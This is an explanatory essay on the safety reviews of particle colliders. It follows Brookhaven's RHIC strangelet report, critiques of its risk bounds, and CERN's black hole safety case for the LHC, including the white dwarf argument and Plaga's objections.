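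The magazine printed his letter in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Wilczek ruled out the black hole but brought up strangelets, which he called a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He mentioned the worry that a strangelet might grow by converting the matter around it, but said this was not plausible. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran a story headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven then received emails, calls and letters from as far away as India and Australia, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*.

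By then RHIC was nearly ready. Commissioning began on 24 June, after a readiness review and permission to operate the ring (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 1999). The first beam of ions circulated two days before the *Sunday Times* article.

Marburger, the laboratory's director, responded on 19 July. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held, 1999), a message to a physics mailing list, reproduces his statement and some of the press coverage. Marburger wrote that responsible scientists had already examined the issue and concluded that there was "no chance" of disaster. He added that he had asked experts "to reduce to a single comprehensive report the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario. He told *Newsday* that he had decided several weeks earlier to commission a paper on why the wilder speculation was not credible. Marburger had therefore announced the conclusion before the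 review began. A worried father who wrote to the laboratory that week asked why Marburger needed a report if there was no chance of disaster.

Marburger appointed Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek to the panel. Jaffe had helped to develop the theory of strangelets, and in July he told *Newsday* that the idea of one threatening the planet was "preposterous". Wilczek had already given his opinion in print. Few people knew more about the subject, but nobody on the panel came to it undecided. They took the strangelet question further than anyone before them. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously studied the possible catastrophic consequences in detail, which is hard to reconcile with Marburger's assurance.

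Brookhaven put the report on its website on 6 October, two days after celebrating the end of commissioning. Publishing it was an improvement on earlier practice. *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators* recalls that an internal committee considered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator created at Berkeley in 1974, could destroy the Earth by making an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter. The committee thought this was a remote possibility and let the work proceed. Outsiders could read Brookhaven's argument, and one of them found a serious mistake in it.

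### The three feared events

The black hole was the easiest to dismiss. Physicists can measure how close an object is to gravitational collapse with the ratio 2GM/Rc², where M is its mass, R its size, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. At a ratio of 1, light can no longer escape. Jaffe and colleagues imagined all the energy of a collision squeezed into a space far smaller than a nucleus, and put the ratio at 10⁻²². (The mass and size they used actually give about 10⁻³³, so the slip exaggerated the danger.)

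The second fear was vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues doubted that theory alone could exclude this, so they used a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees estimated that cosmic rays had collided with comparable energy about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe from which such a disaster could already have reached us. The panel expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Dividing that by 10⁴⁷ gives a risk bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This bound is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, so its bound is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

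Most of the report was about the strangelet. Ordinary matter consists of up and down quarks. A strange quark is heavier and normally decays into one of these. But quarks of the same kind cannot share a state, so in a dense lump the extra ones must occupy states of higher energy. Turning some of them into strange quarks can then lower the lump's total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into it spontaneously, because many quarks would have to become strange quarks at once.

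A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. The enlarged strangelet might then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth after growing to about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might eventually leave a ball with the mass of the planet and a radius of about 100 metres. A positive strangelet would instead collect a cloud of electrons, like any nucleus, and sit harmlessly in the wall of the machine.

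Jaffe and colleagues identified four conditions for a disaster, all of which would have to hold:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches had found no sign of it, and the panel thought this "unlikely, but not impossible".
2. Very small strangelets last long enough to come to rest in surrounding matter, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second. Surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones.
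3. A collision can produce one. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, and the panel repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.
4. The stable form is negative. Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain fewer of them than of the others, which makes it positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to break the matter apart.

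The panel had its best numbers for the third condition. Experiments at the AGS, an older accelerator at Brookhaven, had measured how quickly the yield of a cluster falls with each added particle. The panel extrapolated from those data and estimated that a negative strangelet about as heavy as 20 protons would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. That puts the chance of producing one during RHIC's ten years at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The panel also expected strangelets to be rarer at higher energies, so older, weaker machines should have been more dangerous than RHIC.

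These are good reasons to think a disaster very unlikely, but it is harder to say how unlikely. The panel stressed that several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. But the first, second and fourth conditions all depend on rough models of the same quark matter, because nobody could solve the underlying theory at the relevant densities. An error in those models could affect all three. Dar and colleagues found it very difficult to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet, but wrote that theorists could not settle the question with the tools they had. They wanted evidence that did not depend on understanding the collisions.

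### How the Moon's survival limits the risk

The usual evidence for safety was the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that collisions are safe because nature has long produced more energetic ones without visible disaster. Marburger had used it in July, pointing out that the Earth and its neighbours had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. But cosmic rays reaching the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the atmosphere, and the panel thought such collisions unlikely to make strange matter, so it turned to the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its soil. The calculation in the revised report goes as follows.

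1. Count the collisions. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second with at least the energy of the AGS. Over five billion years that makes about 10²⁸ collisions.
2. Match the energy. RHIC's nuclei meet head-on, whereas a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target and spends most of its energy on carrying the debris forward. To equal RHIC it must arrive with 200 times the energy of a RHIC beam. Cosmic rays that energetic are rarer, which leaves about 2 × 10²² collisions.
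3. Allow for break-up. A strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and would smash into other nuclei in the soil before it could stop. One made at RHIC could be slow. The panel assumed that a lunar strangelet was a million times less likely to survive, which leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions.
4. Use the Moon's survival. If each collision has a probability p of producing a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have suffered about 2 × 10¹⁶ × p of them. Had this number been much greater than 1, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. So p is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.
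5. Multiply by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. The chance of disaster over ten years is then at most about 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The panel's bounds depend heavily on which natural collisions count as good substitutes for collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC. The table shows the revised bounds under different assumptions.

| What it takes to make a dangerous strangelet | Equivalent lunar collisions | Bound on the risk over ten years |
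|---|---|---|
| Iron nuclei, at AGS energies | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| One nucleus as heavy as gold, at AGS energies | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron nuclei, at RHIC energies | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| One nucleus as heavy as gold, at RHIC energies | 2 × 10¹¹ | None (the calculation gives 1) |
| Any collision, if strangelets emerge only at rest midway between the two nuclei | None | None |

Jaffe and colleagues took the strongest of these bounds very seriously, because they believed lower energies favoured strangelets and saw iron as a reasonable substitute for gold. They called the assumption in the last row "bizarre". But Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the bound can fail even without that assumption. If only gold striking gold makes dangerous strangelets in any number, the Moon's survival is uninformative, because such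 collisions are too rare there.

Kent added that a bound on the risk is no more reliable than the assumptions behind it. Anyone who uses the Moon's survival to claim a risk below 2 in a million has to be confident that the chance of error in each step of the argument is also below 2 in a million. He was deliberately playing devil's advocate, and recommended that one team argue for safety and another look for flaws, whereas Brookhaven had asked one panel to do both.

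### The argument from supernovae

Dar and colleagues had already seen that if strangelets emerge only at rest midway between the colliding nuclei, those made on the Moon would always be moving at close to the speed of light and would break up. They looked instead to space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies, as nuclei do in a collider. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to survive.

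Dar and colleagues counted only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energies or above. These collisions are very rare, but they have been happening across the galaxy for about ten billion years. Taking p again as the chance that a collision produces a strangelet, they calculated that space now contains about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets per cubic centimetre. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would start with about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.

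One strangelet could consume the whole star in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets could cause at most half that many explosions, because astronomers would have noticed more explosions of a completely new type. This is true only if p is below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying that limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million, over ten years.

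The supernova bound is stronger than most of the lunar bounds and uses harsher assumptions about how strangelets form. But it holds only if strangelets survive in space for millions of years, until a star forms around them. A strangelet that lasted only a second would disappear harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have plenty of time to stop and start growing. Kent found other ways the bound could fail. For example, absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, might make a strangelet harmless, while absorbing heavier nuclei might not.

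If strangelets were short-lived, that would not weaken the lunar argument, because a strangelet created on the Moon would meet matter at once. A critic who rejects both bounds has to assume that strangelets are short-lived and that the lunar collisions are poor substitutes for RHIC's. The panel considered this contrived, but conceded in the revised report that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

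### The "comfortable margin of error"

The first version of the report, from September 1999, contained no such concession and presented the lunar results differently. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that p was just large enough for RHIC to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and calculated how many the Moon would then have had. They got 10,000 for iron at RHIC energies and 50,000 for gold striking iron at AGS energies. They said these results left "a comfortable margin of error".

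The Moon's survival rules out a collider almost certain to destroy the Earth, but it can't exclude a 1 in 10,000 chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet. If RHIC were almost certain to make one, the Moon should have suffered 10,000 fatal events and would have had practically no chance of surviving. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number of fatal events falls to one, and the Moon's probability of escaping rises to e⁻¹, or about 37%. In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed that the panel had overlooked this.

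The same confusion appeared elsewhere. The panel described the supernova limit on p as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", but it meant the value at which RHIC would be expected to make a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound allows about one expected catastrophe.

After Kent's criticism, the panel converted their results into probabilities and recalculated them. They had originally ignored that most strangelets made at RHIC would also break up before stopping. Including this made the lunar bounds about ten times stronger, so the weakest bound that still gave a limit went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. They deleted the remarks about comfortable margins and thanked Kent for correspondence on risk analysis.

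They also changed the basis of their case for safety. In the first version they wrote that "whenever possible we strive not to rely on theory alone", but in the revised one they wrote of the cosmic-ray evidence that "we do not consider these empirical analyses central to the argument for safety". The original conclusion, as quoted in Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, listed "existing empirical evidence" first among the reasons for excluding a catastrophe. In the later version, they put physical laws first and claimed empirical support only "where the data exists".

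The panel could fairly reply that an assumption that spoils a bound does not make a strangelet more likely, and that the theoretical objections to the disaster were as strong as before. But the public had heard a different argument. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), which announced the report, Marburger argued that nature had been making comparable collisions for billions of years without any disaster. The empirical bounds had been the answer to a complaint by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote in a *Nature* commentary quoted by Kent that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough".

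Kent thought the revision was scientifically adequate but was troubled by its implications for public policy. He cautiously stated his understanding that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. But Brookhaven had permission to operate the ring before the panel existed, so if Kent is right, officials must have relied on the report at some later stage. Either way, the laboratory should have told the government and the press that the argument had changed. Officials who had been satisfied by the original argument could easily have accepted the revised one too, but nobody appears to have asked them.

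### What survivors can observe

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even a correctly calculated bound can be biased, because observers can only find that they have survived. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they wrote that vacuum decay might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and that the Earth might have been very lucky so far.

This bias greatly weakens the vacuum calculation by Hut and Rees, who had treated our existence as evidence that none of those 10⁴⁷ collisions caused a disaster. It probably weakens the lunar bound too, because Dar and colleagues thought that a runaway conversion of the Earth would end in an explosion, and if the Moon had exploded in the same way, there might be nobody here to notice. The bias has little effect on the supernova argument, because astronomers can safely watch a star explode in another galaxy.

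Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they pointed to the other planets, none of which has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and to very old stars. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out because it travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. For this they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if regions of space were often destroyed, few would last long enough to form a planet that late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so they put the risk from accelerators at no more than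 one in a trillion a year.

Kent disputed this figure too. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he argued that if planets are destroyed at a constant rate, one that forms late is as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's formation date is then uninformative. It matters only if the catastrophe could also have ruined the region before the planet formed. That is a reasonable assumption for vacuum decay, but a stray strangelet would be unlikely to stay in the region until a solar system formed. Kent's objection therefore weakens the date argument most for strangelets and black holes, though Tegmark and Bostrom can still appeal to the surviving planets in those cases.

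Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. He wrote that the factor is only 10 on the Brookhaven panel's most conservative assumptions, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion a year. Tegmark and Bostrom had corrected for the bias in what survivors see but still relied on the panel's assumptions about which natural collisions resemble those at RHIC.

### What RHIC found

After the panel's review, Scientific American reported on a new study of strangelets of various sizes and said it should remove any remaining doubts about their safety. According to CERN, RHIC had run for eight years by 2008 and its searches had found no strangelets. This fits the panel's prediction, but finding none is limited evidence about particles that might appear only once in many billions of collisions. The panel had made the same point about earlier searches at the AGS and CERN, which at best had ruled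 out rates above roughly one in a billion collisions. RHIC's measurements of ordinary particles were probably more useful, because they tested the models that had led the panel to expect hardly any strangelets.

Black holes returned to the news when Horatiu Nastase, a physicist at Brown University, claimed that RHIC's collisions could produce an analogue of one. On Brookhaven National Laboratory's page about the episode, the physicist Dmitri Kharzeev explains that the resemblance is mathematical. Nastase compared the fireball created in a collision with a black hole in an imaginary world with a different number of dimensions. The real fireball cannot grow by absorbing matter.

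Some critics still thought the risks deserved an investigation, however small they were (Zyga, 2014). They had a reasonable point about the calculations. The panel had assumed ten years of running and 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, but RHIC ran for about 25 years, with upgrades, and the bounds grow in proportion to the number of collisions. RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, and Brookhaven plans to reuse much of the machine in a new collider for electrons and ions.

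## How did CERN's safety case for the Large Hadron Collider change?

The Brookhaven panel dismissed black holes because it assumed the ordinary law of gravity, under which gravity is far too weak to squeeze a collision's energy into one. By 2002 several theorists, including Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had worked out what would happen if space had extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. Gravity would spread into them, so at very short distances it would be much stronger than the ordinary law predicts. CERN had designed the LHC to collide protons at a combined energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). If gravity became strong at a few TeV, the machine might make a microscopic black hole every second.

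CERN needed a new argument that the collider was safe. Its director-general asked six scientists, one of them a CERN physicist, for a new study, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*. In their 2003 report, they conceded that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but said these posed no conceivable risk because they would evaporate almost at once.

According to a calculation Stephen Hawking published in 1974, black holes evaporate. They must give off radiation and so lose mass, and the smaller they are, the hotter they get and the faster they radiate. A black hole from the LHC would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so physicists expected it to vanish before it reached the detector wall. Nearly all physicists accept Hawking's result, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation directly.

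Two papers soon questioned the prediction that black holes radiate. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer wrote that it rested on dubious assumptions and that physicists should take non-radiating black holes seriously. A year later William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real black holes radiate. Unruh was harder to ignore because he had helped establish the theory. Neither paper mentioned the LHC, and Unruh told the *New York Times* that critics of the collider had missed his point. He said physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

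Physicists had another reason to expect rapid decay, which does not depend on Hawking's derivation. In quantum mechanics, an object that forms from colliding particles can decay into the same kinds of particles unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law forbids this for a black hole made from quarks. But this argument is also theoretical. In 2007, after questions from journalists and the public, CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group to reexamine the matter.

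### How many LHC experiments has nature already run?

The group's report, by Ellis and colleagues, begins with its own version of the cosmic-ray argument. To match a head-on collision at the LHC, a proton from space needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, some 14,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beam. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying these gives the number of such impacts so far:

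5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC's two largest detectors were each due to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over their working lives, or 2 × 10¹⁷ together. Dividing the number of comparable cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth by that total gives roughly 175,000. Ellis and colleagues rounded this to about a hundred thousand, the number of complete LHC programmes to which the Earth's past collisions are equivalent. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its total is about a billion.

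The count assumes that the cosmic rays are protons. In an iron nucleus, 56 protons and neutrons share the energy, so the nucleus needs 56 times as much energy as a single proton. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) estimated that even if every cosmic ray were iron, the Earth would have had about 2 × 10²⁰ suitable collisions, still more than a thousand times the LHC's total.

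The main difficulty is speed, as it was for strangelets on the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at almost the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge it could pass through the Earth without slowing much. The LHC's head-on collisions would make slower black holes. Most would still exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that neutral black holes from the LHC would be safe, however many cosmic rays have hit the planet.

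This objection does not apply to two of the other feared products. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread whatever its initial speed, and matter slows a magnetic monopole (a particle with a single magnetic pole) so strongly that the Earth would stop it. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues used RHIC's data to argue that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make them. However, Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers weakens their argument about vacuum decay, which relied on the universe's survival.

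### From charged black holes to eight white dwarfs

Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist in the safety group, spent nine months on the problem. They assumed for the sake of argument that black holes do not evaporate, and asked what would happen to one that stayed inside the Earth. They narrowed the danger in three steps.

Most black holes formed from quarks would start with some electric charge, and physicists understand well how ordinary matter slows charged particles. Giddings and Mangano began by calculating that the Earth would stop a charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (physicists give particle masses in units of energy) and that the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. If such black holes were dangerous, the Sun would have trapped many of them and would not have survived for billions of years. A dangerous black hole must therefore be neutral. It would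 lose its charge through the creation of pairs of particles in a strong electric field, a process that resembles the one behind Hawking radiation. A stable, neutral black hole would require the first process to work and the second to fail, which is hard to justify because the two are so similar.

They then calculated how fast a neutral black hole could grow. At first it would be so small that it would rarely meet anything to absorb. Its later growth would depend on the range of the stronger, short-range gravity, which is roughly the size of the extra dimensions. If gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV, two extra dimensions would each have a radius of about half a millimetre, while four would each be smaller than an atom. With three or more extra dimensions, the black hole would therefore take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth.

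| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | How long a dense star could last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (fastest case) | 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 billion years | About 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years after capture (neutron star) |

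Giddings and Mangano called the times for five and six dimensions "too short to provide comfortable constraints". They needed an object that could stop a fast, neutral black hole, and even the Sun is not dense enough. A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, has about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Any black holes that cosmic rays made at its surface would slow down inside it, sink and grow.

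Not every white dwarf will do. It must be heavy enough to stop the black hole, and its magnetic field must be weak, because a strong field drains energy from cosmic rays before they land. It must also be old enough to have been destroyed by now if the danger were real. Giddings and Mangano listed eight stars that appeared to qualify, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. (They noted that another measurement gave one of the eight a lower mass.)

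Luck is unlikely to explain the survival of these stars. Even on the least favourable assumptions about cosmic rays, Giddings and Mangano expected a suitable white dwarf to collect more than 100 black holes in 50 million years, and one would be enough to destroy it. They also estimated that, in comparable conditions, a black hole would take about 19,000 times as long to consume the Earth as to consume a white dwarf. The growth and white dwarf arguments also overlap. A black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth if ordinary gravity takes over at distances below about 20 nanometres, and the survival of white dwarfs rules out the danger if it takes over above about 1.5 nanometres.

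Neutron stars are denser still and would stop almost anything, but their magnetic fields are much stronger. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the companion, and some of these would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. This works only if cosmic rays include enough protons or other light nuclei, which was likely but not certain, so they treated the argument as additional support.

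### Who checked the argument?

Ellis and colleagues based their conclusions about stable black holes on a paper by Giddings and Mangano. Mangano was one of the group's five members, and he and Giddings thanked the other four for their help in the paper's acknowledgements. Johnson notes that the first version of the group's report listed all five in CERN's Theory Division, while a revision that September dropped Igor Tkachev's CERN affiliation and left only his Moscow institute. Nobody presented this group as independent, although the 2003 panel had been presented that way. Giddings did not work for CERN while he was writing, but by 2009 he held a visiting position that CERN had granted him in 2006.

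The President of the CERN Council, the assembly of the member states, then asked CERN's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion on both documents. The committee formed a panel of five physicists: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. None of them had written either document, and 't Hooft had a Nobel prize for work in theoretical physics. The full committee endorsed the panel's four-page opinion, the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, which restates the arguments and adds no calculations.

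This was a better arrangement than Brookhaven's, since people other than the authors had to read the argument and sign a verdict. The committee exists to advise CERN on its scientific programme, though, so it was independent of the authors but not of the laboratory. According to Johnson, CERN also kept both documents from the public until the committee had approved them. Giddings and Mangano had consulted more than 30 colleagues, but outside critics saw the argument only a few months before the LHC was due to start.

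### Did the wording harden?

Johnson observes that the assurances became stronger as the argument moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote that stable black holes "present no conceivable danger". Although nobody had added any evidence since the first statement, the committee concluded that there was "no danger of whatever kind" and called the work a proof.

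The quotations are accurate, and the committee did overstate the case. It called the astronomical data irrefutable, where Giddings and Mangano had called them solid, and said the proof relied only on experimental facts and firmly established theory. But nobody has ever seen a microscopic black hole, and the calculation of how one slows down in a white dwarf depends on a model of how it absorbs and deflects particles. The committee was more careful in its discussion, where it accepted that a stable, neutral black hole trapped in the Earth was "conceivable" and could be dangerous if it grew fast enough, before explaining why the white dwarfs ruled this out.

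Other parts of Johnson's criticism are weaker. The 2003 panel had already written that black holes presented no "conceivable risk", so Ellis and colleagues were repeating CERN's earlier language. Johnson also says the committee was wrong to cite the Sun, because Giddings and Mangano had relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, but they did use the Sun's survival as evidence against danger from charged black holes. And he describes the 2008 report as a retreat from the argument that black holes would evaporate. Ellis and colleagues no longer depended on that argument, but they still gave it as their main theoretical reason to expect no danger.

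His objection to the figure of a hundred thousand LHC programmes is stronger. Ellis and colleagues gave the figure early in their paper, adding that "the planet still exists", but explained only later why this comparison with cosmic rays fails for neutral black holes. A reader who stopped after the first few pages would have seen only the weaker argument and thought it conclusive.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes experimenters more broadly for dropping old safety arguments as physics undermined them and adopting new ones. This fairly describes the move from arguments about weak gravity to arguments about black hole evaporation, and then about white dwarfs. Each new argument reached the same conclusion, which might suggest that the conclusion came first. But the last change was an improvement, because Giddings and Mangano accepted the critics'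 main premise, that black holes might not evaporate, and still found no danger.

### Plaga's objections

The most careful criticism came from Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had moved into the German civil service. Seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano published, Plaga praised their methods in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) but argued that some risk remained. He made two separate objections.

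Plaga suggested that a black hole might ruin the Earth but leave a white dwarf unharmed. He used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted, but more powerfully as they grow. In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about a kilogram within three milliseconds. It then stops growing, because its radiation pushes matter away so hard that it can absorb only as much energy as it radiates. It would go on releasing about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second and 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. In a white dwarf, a similar black hole would release about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star already loses by cooling, so astronomers wouldn't notice it.

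The other objection concerned very light black holes. Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum mass of three times the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because their equations are reliable only above that mass. Plaga replied that the LHC might also make lighter ones, whose behaviour nobody can predict, and that these might pass straight through a white dwarf.

Giddings and Mangano replied to Plaga within 19 days, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). By Johnson's account, they said that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently. They also said, in one sentence each, that an equation in their original paper excluded his scenario and that the scenario's basis seemed implausible. They did not respond to the objection about light black holes. Plaga denied the inconsistency in a revised version of his paper, and Johnson found no further reply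 by late 2009.

The radiating black hole is the weaker of the two objections. Giddings and Mangano had already pointed out that a white dwarf would contain many black holes, and that their combined radiation would disturb its cooling. Even if every cosmic ray were iron, their figures for five dimensions imply at least 7,000 new black holes every million years, or some 700,000 in a star 100 million years old. At Plaga's estimate of the power, that many black holes would give off about 70 times as much energy as the star loses by cooling. Plaga replied that they might merge and so remain few, and said this needed further study. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, whose model he had used, wrote a paper with Sergio Fabi arguing against catastrophic black hole growth at the LHC.

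The objection about light black holes is harder to rebut because it concerns a range where everyone agrees the theory is unreliable. Giddings and Mangano did have a relevant general principle, which is that a black hole that can capture matter in the Earth should also capture and scatter matter as it passes through a star. A dangerous black hole would have to interact too weakly to stop in a white dwarf but strongly enough to grow in the Earth. That makes the scenario less plausible, but they should have said so in their reply.

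Plaga suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in small steps rather than abandon it. The idea has some merit, because most black holes would escape from the Earth, and detectors might register a number of them before one stayed behind. CERN did start at lower energy, but it did so because a faulty electrical connection had damaged the machine during testing in 2008. After repairs, CERN decided to run it in 2009 and 2010 at no more than 7 TeV, half its design energy.

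Before the accident, John Ellis had told CERN staff that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group had been right. But a few weeks of safe operation could only be evidence against fast disasters, such as the one Plaga described. In the scenarios that had led Giddings and Mangano to study white dwarfs, a trapped black hole would grow unnoticed for thousands of years.

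CERN treated its other critics with less patience. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, had calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth in just over five years. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute, to comment. He found the argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record but never formally answered Rössler itself.

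### Would the argument work for a stronger collider?

In its endorsement, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the white dwarf argument was "entirely valid for the LHC" but would need further work before anyone applied it to colliders of much higher energy. Heavier black holes are harder to stop, so a star dense enough to stop any that the LHC could make may not be dense enough to stop those its successors could make. The neutron star argument extends to higher energies, but the committee wanted astronomers to confirm the argument's assumptions about cosmic rays and neutrinos first.

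Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did some of this work for a proposed 100 TeV collider, about seven times as energetic as the LHC. They concentrated on six dimensions, because with more, the black holes would again grow too slowly to matter. They excluded stable black holes that keep their charge. They could exclude neutral ones only if the Planck scale is below 7.3 TeV, because above that a white dwarf might fail to stop them. They estimated that the collider could make black holes up to a Planck scale of almost 14 TeV, so the white dwarf evidence doesn't exclude neutral black holes if the Planck scale is between those two values.

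Sokolov and Pshirkov also made a less cautious assumption than Giddings and Mangano. They set the minimum black hole mass at five times the Planck scale instead of three, which leaves more room for Plaga's objection about light black holes. But they corrected a simplification in the earlier paper, where Giddings and Mangano had given every black hole the lowest possible mass when estimating how many would stay in the Earth. For the 100 TeV machine, this would miss 30% to 50% of the black holes that stay. The error does not affect the white dwarf argument, which does not depend on this estimate.

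They regarded the remaining gap as a loophole and still considered evaporation an inevitable consequence of quantum theory. Better measurements of which nuclei make up the most energetic cosmic rays would strengthen the neutron star argument and could help close the gap. Detecting neutrinos above 100,000 TeV, about ten times the highest neutrino energy recorded when they wrote, could also help close it.

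## How small must the risk be, and how far can a safety argument be trusted?

Neither Brookhaven nor CERN said in advance what risk of destroying the Earth would be too large. After the trouble over RHIC's figures, CERN stopped giving figures. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. Without a stated limit, nobody could check whether the physicists' bounds were good enough. By one account, a scientist did set a limit in the 1940s, before the first atomic bomb.

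### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists at Berkeley was discussing whether an atomic explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did a rough calculation and found that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

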